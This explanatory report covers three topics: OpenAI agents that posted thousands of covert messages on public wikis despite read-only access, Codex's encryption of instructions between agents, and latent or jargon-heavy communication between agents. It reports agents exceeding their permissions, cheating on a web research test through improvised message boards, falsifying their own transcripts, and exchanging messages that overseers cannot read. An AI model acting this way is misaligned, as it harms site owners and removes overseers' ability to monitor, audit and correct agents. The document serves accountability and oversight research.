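Anyone could read this channel without a password or key. At least two parties saw it while it was in use, and neither made it public. The moderator who cleaned up on 2 June may well have mistaken the posts for the link spam that is common on open wikis. If the researchers are right about the visits of 21 June, OpenAI knew what the posts were.

Everyone else would have had to suspect that AI agents were exchanging messages on old wikis and search for them. The researchers did so only because of the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website software might accept posts from agents that had only read access. Its list included early wikis, and the researchers found DseWiki by searching such sites. They published their findings almost four months after the first test post.

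Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that outsiders found the posts by searching the open web. However, the June visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI had noticed them long before. The company has not said whether this happened through monitoring or by chance.

Once the researchers had found the messages, they could copy and publish them without OpenAI's permission because the wikis were public. Willison then turned their data into a database that anyone can search. METR's investigators had to work on OpenAI's terms, but they could read the agents' chains of thought and see what the agents had done between messages. The wiki researchers could do neither, so an agent that copied an answer without posting anything would not appear in their collection.

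The publication also set off a wider search. Within days, volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On one of them, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, agents made nearly 30 edits from May to July (Fortune, 2026). Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) counts more than 20 further sites, including RubyGems, a directory of software packages, and link shorteners run by universities. The counts differ because each group counts differently and the search was still going on. They are also much less certain than the DseWiki findings. Axios notes that most of the finds are small, that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and that volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. Reuters described the behaviour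 as "closer to spam" than hacking.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki posts. The visits suggest it knew by 21 June. Seetharaman and Satter's two sources said in early September that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which could mean June but more likely means July or August. Both dates could be right if the staff who stopped the agents did not tell senior managers straight away, as happened with the board inside OpenAI's network.

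The documents establish what the company told others after that.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI disclosed about the wikis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 29 members of the House of Representatives ask about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents | No answer yet |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the attack | Nothing |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to the House members | A footnote on "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" |
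| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | A spokesperson says OpenAI cannot respond to a report it has not seen |
| 5 September | OpenAI posts its statement on X | Confirms that its agents wrote to several sites |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI | The Commission will not say when it arrived |

The House members had asked questions that should have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki posts. In their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they asked how often models had reached the open internet without authorisation during training or evaluation. OpenAI might have argued that this question did not apply, since the agents on the research task were allowed to read the web. But the members also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those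 events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. That question almost certainly covers the wiki posts, because the agents had read-only access and posted thousands of messages.

On 2 September, Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count the activities mentioned in the footnote of 31 August (Casar, 2026). Congress could not tell whether the footnote referred to the wikis, to the agents that got out through the internal software store, or to both. Casar gave the company until 15 September to respond in full, and the researchers had already published by then.

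There is no public sign that OpenAI told Leitner anything before the story broke. He found out only recently that a swarm of OpenAI agents had used several of his wikis, according to Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten*. In its statement, OpenAI mentioned notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways, but it was discussing the Hugging Face investigation and did not say whether Leitner was among them. Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* reports that he has since put a notice about the agents' activity on the front page. In early September he also began to require a password for editing the wiki, which had been open for about 25 years.

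It is unclear whether OpenAI's European filing was on time. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within 15 days according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. If that deadline applied and OpenAI knew on 21 June, it had until 6 July. But in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) argues that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Without the filing date, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can answer either question.

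### OpenAI's answer to its critics

Before publication, the company's spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. This seems fair as a description of the two tasks. But the August report called the Hugging Face attack an outlier, and readers could have judged that claim better if they had known about the wikis. In the same months, agents on a web research test that involved no hacking had also improvised a message board and used it to cheat. The report disclosed that agents in training had occasionally left each other notes in shared systems, but gave no hint that they had done so thousands of times on other people's websites.

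OpenAI gave a different reason in its statement of 5 September. It said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, as a research question to cover in publications such as the system cards that accompany new models. It considered the wiki posts similar to cases it had already shared, and said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such events. It promised to publish a framework within weeks.

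This argument has some merit, because a company that trains agents at scale will see a lot of odd behaviour and cannot issue a notice about all of it. The argument is much weaker when the behaviour affects someone else's property. A paragraph in a system card does not help a wiki operator who is deleting pages by hand, and OpenAI could have e-mailed him without an industry standard.

Seetharaman and Satter also report, citing four people, that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into the wider pattern but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison calls this denial specific and quite narrow, and it leaves open whether anyone outside the legal team objected. He also finds a cover-up hard to understand when the evidence was on public websites, but that evidence had been there since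 May without causing OpenAI any trouble.

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other sites, and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 "covert messages" on public websites. The visits of 21 June suggest that OpenAI did find the messages and kept quiet, although Blumenthal's second question assumes it missed them. Also on 9 September, the company asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. It also said that its broader review had found nothing that matched the severity or scale of the Hugging Face attack, TechSpot reports.

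A later disclosure also came from outside OpenAI. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened the foundation's servers with millions of requests. The foundation discovered the activity itself, and OpenAI apparently learned of it from outside the company, according to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026).

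## Encrypted instructions between agents in OpenAI's Codex

Since June 2026, Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and changing software, has encrypted the instructions that one agent gives another. OpenAI can read them, but the customer the agents are working for cannot. OpenAI designed this private channel itself, but it never meant its agents to have the message boards they used to attack Hugging Face and to cheat on web research.

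The model behind Codex runs on OpenAI's servers. A program on the customer's computer, called the client, carries out the model's commands and keeps a log. The main agent can divide a large job among subagents, which work in parallel. It writes an instruction for each subagent and combines their results into one answer. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a code review in which three agents look for errors, security flaws and missing tests. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once. Subagents can create subagents of their own, and there is no fixed limit on the total.

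### How the instructions became unreadable

*Codex Is Still Open Source*, an analysis of the change, shows a log entry from before and after. An instruction that used to appear as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" is now a string of ciphertext. According to the analysis, the main agent writes the instruction on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt it before sending it to the client. Anyone can inspect the client's code, but the client has no key to decrypt the instruction. It stores the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent. The servers then decrypt it and give the subagent the plain text.

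Codex's encryption of instructions between agents resembles end-to-end encryption in that the customer's own computer carries the messages but is not meant to read them. It applies when an agent creates a subagent, sends it a message or gives it further work.

Codex already encrypted two other kinds of text: the model's reasoning and the compressed history of long sessions. According to the analysis, instructions are different because they set another agent to work, whereas reasoning only records how a model reached its answer. The distinction is a good one, since a company that lets its staff think in private will still expect to see the orders they give in its name.

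### Models affected

*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI added the encryption to Codex's code on 5 June and released it on 8 June. On 14 July, a new version made the encrypted system the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two larger models in that family. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that another change that day removed task text from the list of running agents. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, kept the older system with readable instructions.

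It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 still uses encrypted instructions. For a while, the setting that should have turned encryption off did not work for that model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI has apparently moved the model back to readable instructions, but Vaughan still listed it as encrypted two days later.

OpenAI has since extended the approach to newer models in its API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. In July, its guide offered the multi-agent feature only with GPT-5.6 models. A later edition adds GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Messages between agents remain encrypted, but the sender, recipient and task name stay readable. The guide's sample record shows that the API also encrypts messages from a subagent back to the main agent. Developers cannot get summaries of the models' reasoning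 while the feature is on. These rules cover the API, so they do not establish exactly what the Codex client now stores.

### The deleted table

Suppose a shop asks Codex to delete old order data from its database. The request could refer to the table "orders_old", which is an unused copy, or to "orders_archive", which the accountants need. The main agent delegates the job to a subagent, which deletes "orders_archive". The shop's log might contain these entries.

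| Time | Who | Entry | Can the shop read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | User | "Clear out the old order data" | Yes |
| 14:02:31 | Main agent | Creates a subagent called "db_cleanup" | Yes |
| 14:02:31 | Main agent | Instruction to "db_cleanup" | No |
| 14:02:50 | Subagent | Command that lists the tables | Yes |
| 14:03:05 | Subagent | Command that deletes "orders_archive" | Yes |
| 14:03:09 | Subagent | Reports that it has removed the old order data | Yes |

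The subagent made the mistake if the missing instruction was "delete orders_old", but the main agent made it if the instruction was "delete orders_archive". The main agent may also have passed on the shop's own words, in which case the vague request at least partly caused the mistake.

Neither agent can pay for the lost table, and both run on OpenAI's models, so any dispute about liability would be between the shop and OpenAI. The shop chose the wording and gave the agents permission to delete tables. OpenAI supplied models that may have misread a request most people would have understood, or that should have asked which table the shop meant. The instruction would not settle the dispute on its own, but it would show at which step the archive became the target. The shop could also use it to decide whether to word its requests more carefully, restrict what subagents can delete, or report a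 fault.

A reader can guess from the other entries what the subagent was told. If it never looked at "orders_old", it had probably been given the name of the archive. Its closing report is weaker evidence because it is the subagent's own account of what it did.

OpenAI may be able to recover the instruction, since the log still holds the ciphertext and OpenAI's servers can decrypt it. But Vaughan notes that OpenAI has not disclosed whether its compliance service for business customers keeps readable copies. The shop would also be asking OpenAI to hand over evidence about a possible fault in its own product.

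The shop could still have prevented the loss. Codex asks for approval of every edit and command until the user marks a folder as trusted, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products at MIT that described Codex before the change. Someone who saw the command to delete "orders_archive" could have refused it, but could not have checked it against the instruction. Vaughan suggests that asking for approval before each delegation would reveal the instruction, but this seems doubtful because OpenAI's servers encrypt the text before the client receives it.

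### Possible reasons for the encryption

The Decoder reports that OpenAI has confirmed the change but has not explained why it made it. The explanations in circulation are therefore guesses.

The most common explanation is that OpenAI wants to stop rivals from imitating its models. One way to do so is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. A main agent's instructions would be useful for this because they show how a strong model divides up a job. The Decoder mentions recent suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had distilled its GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. OpenAI's guide includes the standing instructions that every main agent and subagent receives, so anything secret must be in what the model writes for a particular job.

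The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible. OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate material so that customers can send it back in later requests without the company storing a readable copy. PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, a Polish summary of an OpenAI article, says the company designed Codex to avoid keeping past sessions on its servers because of privacy promises to business customers. This explains why the customer's computer holds the instruction, but not why the customer can't read it, since the client used to store the same text unencrypted.

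*Codex Is Still Open Source* also mentions message integrity. Malicious software on the customer's machine could alter an instruction on its way to the subagent. Suitable encryption would prevent that, and so would a digital signature on readable text.

Of the three reasons, only protection against imitation requires hiding the text from the customer, so it is the most likely. The protection is incomplete. Vaughan describes a workaround in which one Codex session writes its recommendations to a file and a second session receives them as its task. A rival could collect a strong model's plans the same way, although it would have to ask for them, and OpenAI might notice the pattern.

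### Effects on competition

If rivals could copy OpenAI's way of coordinating agents from customers' logs, the company would have less reason to invest in it. That is an argument for some secrecy, and businesses of all kinds keep their methods from competitors. But OpenAI is also keeping its methods from the customers who pay for the agents' work.

Customers lose some of their ability to check the product. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that subagents can increase the number of tokens a job uses, which generally raises its price. Because customers can't read the instructions, they have to infer whether two subagents had the same assignment from the commands each one ran. Developers who write standing guidance for Codex also can't see how the main agent applies it when it delegates. When a job goes badly, they can't tell whether the planning or the execution was at fault, which makes it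 harder to compare Codex with a competing tool.

Encryption also makes it harder to replace part of Codex. If the instructions were readable, a developer could in principle adapt the open-source client to use another company's cheaper model for the subagents. But only OpenAI's servers can decrypt the encrypted instructions, so a rival's model cannot follow them. Several developers also reported that subagents running OpenAI's own models could not start because decryption failed, in some cases when both agents used the same model.

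Customers can still get around the restriction by switching to Luna, whose reasoning is weaker, or by having their own software divide up the work and start a separate session for each part. With the second option, the instructions are files on the customer's own disk, and some of the sessions could use another company's model, but the customer would have to build and maintain software that Codex otherwise provides. Vaughan points out that similar questions about what an operator can reconstruct apply to Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If enough buyers ask for complete records, vendors may start to compete to provide them.

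### The proposal for a readable copy

On 13 June Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, asked OpenAI to restore the record. Remizov (2026), in *Regression*, which is issue 28058 on Codex's public GitHub page, argues that the change removed a readable audit trail. His proposal leaves the encryption in place. Vaughan describes how it would work:

- The subagent would receive its instruction in encrypted form, as it does now.
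- A second, compulsory field would contain the task in plain text, and the client would save it in the local history.
- The client would reject any instruction whose readable field was empty.
- The two fields together could take up no more than 8 KiB per message.

Users could choose between encryption alone, encryption with an audit copy, and plain text. Remizov has built a modified client to demonstrate the idea.

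The readable copies would need little storage, since 100 messages at the maximum size would take up less than a megabyte. The client cannot decrypt the instruction, so the main agent would presumably have to write each task twice, once for the readable version. That would use extra tokens. More seriously, the two versions could differ, by accident or otherwise, and the client could not tell. METR found that OpenAI agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which makes this risk hard to dismiss. OpenAI could remove the risk by making the readable copy on its servers from the same text that it encrypts.

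Vaughan argues that OpenAI can encrypt messages in delivery and still keep a readable audit copy. That works if the encryption is meant to protect privacy or message integrity. If it is meant to prevent distillation, the audit copy would defeat the purpose, because a rival could collect the plain text from it. OpenAI could then limit the copies to business customers that agree not to train models on them, or release them only after an incident. Either arrangement would help the shop with the deleted table, though an individual developer might get no copy.

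Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the requested changes, saying "the protocol remains under development". When Vaughan checked on 27 July, the issue was still open and the company had given no official answer. Unfinished software is a fair reason to delay a permanent format for audit records, but a weaker one for making the encrypted system the default in the meantime, especially for companies preparing for the EU's logging rules.

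### Private data in agents' messages

A company might decide that it doesn't need to read the instructions if it checks the finished work. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested how many leaks of private data such a check would miss.

The researchers wrote 1,000 tasks, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task typically came with 29 items of private information, of which the agents needed about three. An agent booking a medical appointment, for example, needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis. Five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated to a worker. After the researchers discarded failed attempts, 4,979 comparisons remained. They counted a leak whenever private information the task did not require appeared in the final output, a message between the agents or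 their shared memory. Software searched for planted markers and standard formats such as social security numbers, and a language model looked for paraphrases.

Splitting the work between two agents reduced the share of runs with a leak in the final output from 43.2% to 27.2%, but the messages between the agents contained a leak in 68.8% of runs. The results varied greatly by model.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in agents' messages | Leak that a check of the output would miss |
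|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

In 2,076 runs, or 41.7%, the agents overshared with each other but the output was clean. The researchers describe this as the share of violations that an output audit misses, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Among runs that leaked anywhere, the share is about 60%, so output audits miss more than the researchers' wording suggests. Hidden leaks with clean outputs were most common in healthcare, where they occurred in 62.4% of all runs.

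These figures measure unnecessary sharing, and the researchers do not claim that outsiders obtained the data. The standard is strict, and one of the paper's definitions treats every private item as off limits in agents' messages, which would include the patient's name in the appointment example. A human expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94, so the detection seems reasonably sound.

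The absolute rates are less dependable than the finding that messages leak more than outputs, which held for all five models and all four fields. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, only 28 to 35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulated attacks in the main experiment, but 69.3% of the main runs without any attack leaked, so something else in the set-up must account for most of the difference. The models are also several generations old, and the experiment never used more than two agents.

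For Codex, the results support arguments both for encrypting agents' messages and for letting the customer's security staff read them. If the messages often contain more private data than they should, encryption protects that data from anyone who gets hold of the log. Security staff would also have a reason to read the messages, because a main agent might pass a subagent a database password that the subagent does not need.

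Filtering messages between agents raises the same problem, because the filter has to read them. In one set of tests, software that cleaned only the final output cut leaks in that output from 48% to 1% but did not reduce leaks between the agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for the agents' messages and shared memory and tried it on 120 tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data the filter removed. In Codex, only OpenAI could run such a filter on the encrypted instructions.

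## Faster exchanges that people cannot read

OpenAI can decrypt the instructions that Codex hides from customers, because a model wrote them in words before the servers encrypted them. Other methods don't use words. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numerical states to another instead of text, so there is no readable message to log or decrypt. Developers are interested in this method because it is fast.

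Agents that do use words can also become hard to follow after working together long enough to develop their own vocabulary. METR's investigators, for example, mistook an agent's name for a stage of a project. Both problems can arise even when nobody intends to keep the exchanges secret.

### Why text is slow

A language model reads much faster than it writes. When it receives a message, it processes all the tokens in parallel. At each layer, or stage of its calculation, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, known as keys and values. It stores these in memory, in what is called the key-value cache, so that it can refer back to the token later. The model has to write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, it runs through all its layers 1,000 times in succession.

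Suppose the furniture maker has one agent that studies the steel market and another that bargains with suppliers. The first writes a 1,000-token report for the second, which takes 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second. If the second agent reads 5,000 tokens a second, it needs 0.2 seconds to build its own cache from the report. Real speeds vary with the model and the hardware, but writing usually takes far longer than reading. A method that only lets the second agent skip the reading can therefore save little time.

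Text also carries less information than the model had available when it chose each word. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, or roughly two bytes. The internal state behind that choice might consist of 4,096 numbers, or 8 kB at two bytes each. Much of that may be of no use to the reader. But if the market agent's calculations gave some weight to two steel forecasts, its report might mention only one, while its internal state could still reflect both.

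### How models exchange internal states

Two methods from late 2025, LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache, show how this works. Normally a model turns its latest internal state into a token, which becomes its next input. In LatentMAS, an agent uses the state itself as the next input, so it can keep working without choosing words. It then passes its key-value cache to the next agent, which continues as if it had done the earlier work itself. Only the last agent writes an answer. The furniture maker's bargaining agent would start with the market agent's working memory instead of a written report.

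A model can use another model's cache directly only if the two have the same internal layout. Cache-to-Cache gets around this with a small neural network, which must be trained separately for each pair of models. The first model reads the material but writes nothing. The network converts the first model's cache into the second model's format and merges it with the second model's own cache. The second model then writes the answer.

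*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites reported gains for LatentMAS of roughly 50 to 80% fewer tokens and three to seven times the speed, compared with groups of agents that exchange text. Time is the fairer measure, because the token figure slightly overstates the savings: each internal step takes a run through the model without adding a token. If the same gain applied to the market agent's report, it would take about three to seven seconds instead of 20. Agents that exchange only a line or two would save less, because they have less to write. Neither range measures whether the answers were correct.

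### The cost in data

The savings in computing come with a large increase in the amount of data that one agent has to send another. Take a model with 32 layers. In each layer it stores keys and values in eight groups, which engineers call heads, of 128 numbers each, and every number takes two bytes. The cache for one token therefore takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. That is about 131 kB per token, or 131 MB for 1,000 tokens. The same 1,000 tokens as English text take up some 4 kB, so the cache is about 33,000 times as large.

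Whether the exchange still saves time depends on the connection between the agents and on which step it replaces. The table compares the time to send the cache with the 20 seconds of writing and 0.2 seconds of reading in the furniture maker's case. It leaves out the time the sending agent spends on internal work.

| Connection | Time to send 131 MB | Faster than writing the report? | Faster than reading the report? |
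|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second, an ordinary office line | 10.5 seconds | Yes | No |
| 1 gigabit a second, a fast office line | 1 second | Yes | No |
| 400 gigabits a second, inside a data centre | 0.003 seconds | Yes | Yes |

Over an office line, the cache is worth sending only if the first agent has not already written the report, because the second agent can read existing text sooner than it could receive the cache. The difference grows with longer histories. The cache for a 20,000-token record would fill 2.6 GB and take 21 seconds to send at one gigabit per second, while the second agent could read the text in four seconds.

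The amount of data also depends on what the method sends. The figure of 131 MB is for copying a whole working memory, but latent messages can be smaller. An agent that condensed its work into 50 internal steps would need to send only about 6.6 MB for them, plus the cache for any documents it had read. Some designs send just one internal state, which at 8 kB is only twice the size of the 1,000-token report, though it may leave out details that the report would have contained.

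Latent communication is therefore most attractive between agents running on the same model inside one company's data centre. In this setting, the company could most easily keep a text record because it controls both agents, but its customers have the least chance of seeing what the agents exchange.

### Agents with different owners

The furniture maker and a hinge supplier would find it much harder to exchange internal states. Their agents would probably run on different models, and someone would first have to build a converter between the two. Kaur and colleagues built such converters from matched examples of internal states from each pair of models, so both sides would have to contribute this data. Commercial developers don't normally give customers access to it.

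Their experiments include pairs of models from different developers, among them Qwen3-0.6B and Mistral-7B, both small by current standards. The models play bidders in a simulated auction. The researchers ran every model on their own test system and had access to its internal states, so the bidders were rivals only within the simulation, and nobody had to decide whether to trust another company's numbers. The results show that different models can be connected, but they leave open whether competing businesses would agree to connect them.

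A supplier would have good reasons to hesitate. Its agent's working memory may contain the supplier's price floor of $2.20, even if the agent's conduct has not revealed it, and the agent has no simple way to remove one fact from millions of numbers. With text, the supplier can at least check the outgoing message for the figure. The buyer worries about what it receives, because it can screen text for malicious instructions but would not know what to look for in a list of internal states.

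If latent communication becomes common, it could also affect competition between the companies that supply agents. A company that provides both the market agent and the bargaining agent could offer the fast connection, while a customer that bought one of them elsewhere would have to use text and wait longer. A rival could remove that disadvantage only if the first company opened its models' internals, which the company has a reason not to do because it wants to prevent imitation.

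### What a record would contain

Kaur and colleagues propose recording the states that agents transmit and linking each one to the receiving agent's next visible action, so that an auditor can examine them together. This would require much more storage than a text log. The furniture maker's agent handles 12,000 messages a day. If each has 100 tokens, a day's text takes up less than 5 MB, while the corresponding caches would take up about 157 GB, or 57 TB a year. A company could afford to keep a sample, or to keep everything for a few days, but that would not help a buyer who discovers a problem a year later.

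Auditors would also have to interpret the stored numbers. An auditor with the right version of the model could load a saved cache and ask the model to summarise it in words, but the model would be writing new text and might leave out or invent something. In the case of the deleted order table in Codex, decrypting the instruction would show whether the main agent named the wrong table. If the agents had exchanged internal states instead, there might be no sentence that named a table, and the shop and OpenAI could reasonably disagree about what a summary proved.

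Overseers would still have the agents' commands, payments and final answers, but these are little help when the result looks acceptable and only the agent's reasoning would reveal a fault. For example, an agent might recommend a supplier because it misread a contract.

### The agents of Emergence World

Agents that write to each other in English may not stay easy to understand. Emergence, a New York company that develops autonomous agents, has observed this in simulated towns where agents work together for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform. The agents share a virtual space supplied with real weather and news, and each has more than 120 tools. The first run put agents in five separate worlds for 15 days.

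The findings about language come from a second run. Emergence described this run as a study of what happens as models become more capable, in an announcement of 15 September that Tech Times UK reproduces in *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). Language was therefore only one part of the study, and the phrase "secret codes" is the newspaper's.

Emergence set up eight worlds with ten agents each, according to *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»* by The Insider, whose journalists reviewed the company's full report. In seven worlds, all the agents ran on one developer's models, and in the eighth they ran on a mixture. Most worlds ran for 16 days. The agents managed resources, built tools and voted on common decisions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) adds that they had a central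 bank and a reputation system, and that the whole run took more than 850,000 model calls. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent would use a new phrase, others would pick it up, and soon they used it without explanation.

| Phrase | Where agents used it | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
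| "the ledger remembers" | Mistral | Past conduct is on record and will affect how others judge you | About 5,000 |
| "cold read" | Mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Putting your own name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it | Not published |
| "clean null" | OpenAI | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence | Not published |
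| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek | An agent that makes tools for others | Not published |

If the Mistral world had ten agents for all 16 days, each used its favourite phrase about 31 times a day. Several of the phrases concern reputation and checking, which agents with a reputation to lose would have reason to discuss.

News reports most often quoted a Claude agent's description of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." A "cold hand" was an independent reviewer, so the paper had presumably gone through three reviews and improved with each. SmarterArticles points out that readers can work out such dense sentences once they learn the vocabulary. Tony Thorne, who runs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the agents' messages to James Joyce and to professional jargon, which only insiders understand.

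### How much was unreadable

The Insider reports that 40% of messages in the Gemini world were unintelligible, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Language models made these judgements, and were told to decide whether an observer with technical training could recover a message's general meaning. SmarterArticles says human reviewers made them, but The Insider is probably right because it worked from the full report and describes the method in more detail.

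The shares therefore do not measure how many messages a person would fail to understand. A person might do better than the models after reading a few days of conversation, or worse after reading one message on its own. But if language models cannot follow the agents, that is still a problem, because overseers with thousands of messages to check will rely on such models to read them.

It is also unclear whether the messages became harder to follow over time, as The Insider and Tech Times UK say. SmarterArticles gives higher shares for the first days of the run, at roughly 55% for Gemini, 50% for OpenAI and over 40% for Claude. If these come from the same measure, the messages must have become easier to follow later. For example, if the Gemini agents wrote equally often every day and the share averaged 55% over the first four days, it must have averaged 35% over the other 12 for a total of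 40%. The early figures might also be brief peaks or come from a different measure. A chart of the daily shares would show how the messages changed.

How often agents repeat a phrase is a poor guide to how well people can read their conversation. The Mistral agents repeated "the ledger remembers" thousands of times, yet SmarterArticles reports that their messages remained broadly legible, as did those of the Qwen agents. About 20% of the DeepSeek agents' messages were unintelligible in the first days. Frequent repetition may even make a phrase easier for outsiders to learn.

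Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes the main limits of Emergence's study. Emergence ran each world once, so the study shows that such language can arise but not how reliably. The differences between developers' models might partly be accidents of a single run. The study is a preprint that other scientists have not yet reviewed. Baronchelli also finds no evidence that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations, and The Insider notes that Emergence does not treat shared jargon as a sign of concealment.

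The agents' profiles, the tools and the settings for both runs are public, but as of September Emergence had not released the full transcripts, which outsiders need to check the claims about language. The shares would also be easier to interpret with a human comparison, because a stranger who opened an engineering team's chat after two weeks would also miss much of it.

Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, summarises a university news article on the study and says that agents developed less slang when they ran on different developers' models. This could matter for agents from different companies. The agents still developed some slang, such as "cold read", which became popular in the mixed world. Because there was only one mixed world, the experiment would need to be repeated before anyone could rely on mixing models as a safeguard.

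### Why language drifts

Baronchelli has spent two decades studying how groups settle on shared words. In a model he and his colleagues published in 2006, simple agents meet in pairs, propose names for a thing and learn from each meeting. The agents use several names at first, but the whole group can settle on one even though no agent is in charge or can see what the others are doing.

The furniture maker's agents could develop a shorthand in the same way. Suppose one agent calls an urgent order "red" and another calls it "rush". Each time "red" gets the right response, both agents become more likely to use it again. After some weeks, every agent might write "red the 10,000" and have no reason to explain it. A manager reading the log for the first time would not know what it meant, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

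Baronchelli and a colleague found the same process in people in 2015. They paid participants for choosing the same name for a face as their partner, and in groups where everyone could meet, one name spread until everyone used it. Experiments with language models in 2025 also produced shared conventions, along with group biases that none of the models had shown individually. A company that tests each of its agents separately could therefore miss a habit that appears only when they work together.

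Pressure to save words can take agents much further from English. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes a simulated emergency in which each agent had information the others lacked and a limited message budget. Afterwards, the agents could discuss what had happened. Capable models developed non-English languages with their own rules for forming words and sentences. New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models too weak to create one. *GlossoGen* presents this as a safety concern because people could not understand the messages.

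The same results suggest that if a new agent can learn the language, a monitoring model might learn it too and translate for the overseer. The overseer would have to start early and keep the translations up to date, and would have no simple way to tell when a translation was wrong.

Saving words explains less of what happened in Emergence's towns. Writing "cold read" instead of "a check by someone with no stake in the outcome" saves eight words, or about 12,000 over 1,472 uses, in a run that consumed nearly 50 billion tokens. The saving would be negligible even if the agents reread each use a hundred times. Agents in such a setting could spell out their terms using relatively few extra tokens. Emergence could test whether they would keep doing so for weeks if told to.

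Earlier stories about secret machine languages had simpler explanations. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that researchers adjusted the model when Facebook's bargaining bots drifted from English. In the 2025 GibberLink demonstration, developers had programmed two voice agents to switch from speech to beeps in a published format that anyone could decode.

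### Who could keep messages readable

Reid and colleagues list this kind of drift separately from agents hiding messages to evade monitoring. A search for suspicious behaviour will not find agents that are using convenient abbreviations, and punishing them for concealment would not address the cause. The useful test is whether someone outside the group can still explain what a sample of messages means.

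Reid and colleagues also divide deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The available controls depend on the arrangement. The furniture maker can require its own agents to maintain a glossary, or replace them when their messages become obscure. If its agents bargain on a marketplace, it can't change how a supplier's agents write, but the marketplace operator could require participants to use plain language. On the open internet, the furniture maker could only refuse to deal with agents it does not understand, and might lose a good price as a result.

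Reid and colleagues warn that some methods of oversight depend on properties of today's models that may not last. The use of ordinary English may be one such property. Models learned to write English from human text, and agents still usually communicate in it, partly because every model can handle it. Once a developer can connect its own agents more efficiently through internal states, it will keep English only if customers or regulators ask for it, or if its own staff need it to find faults.

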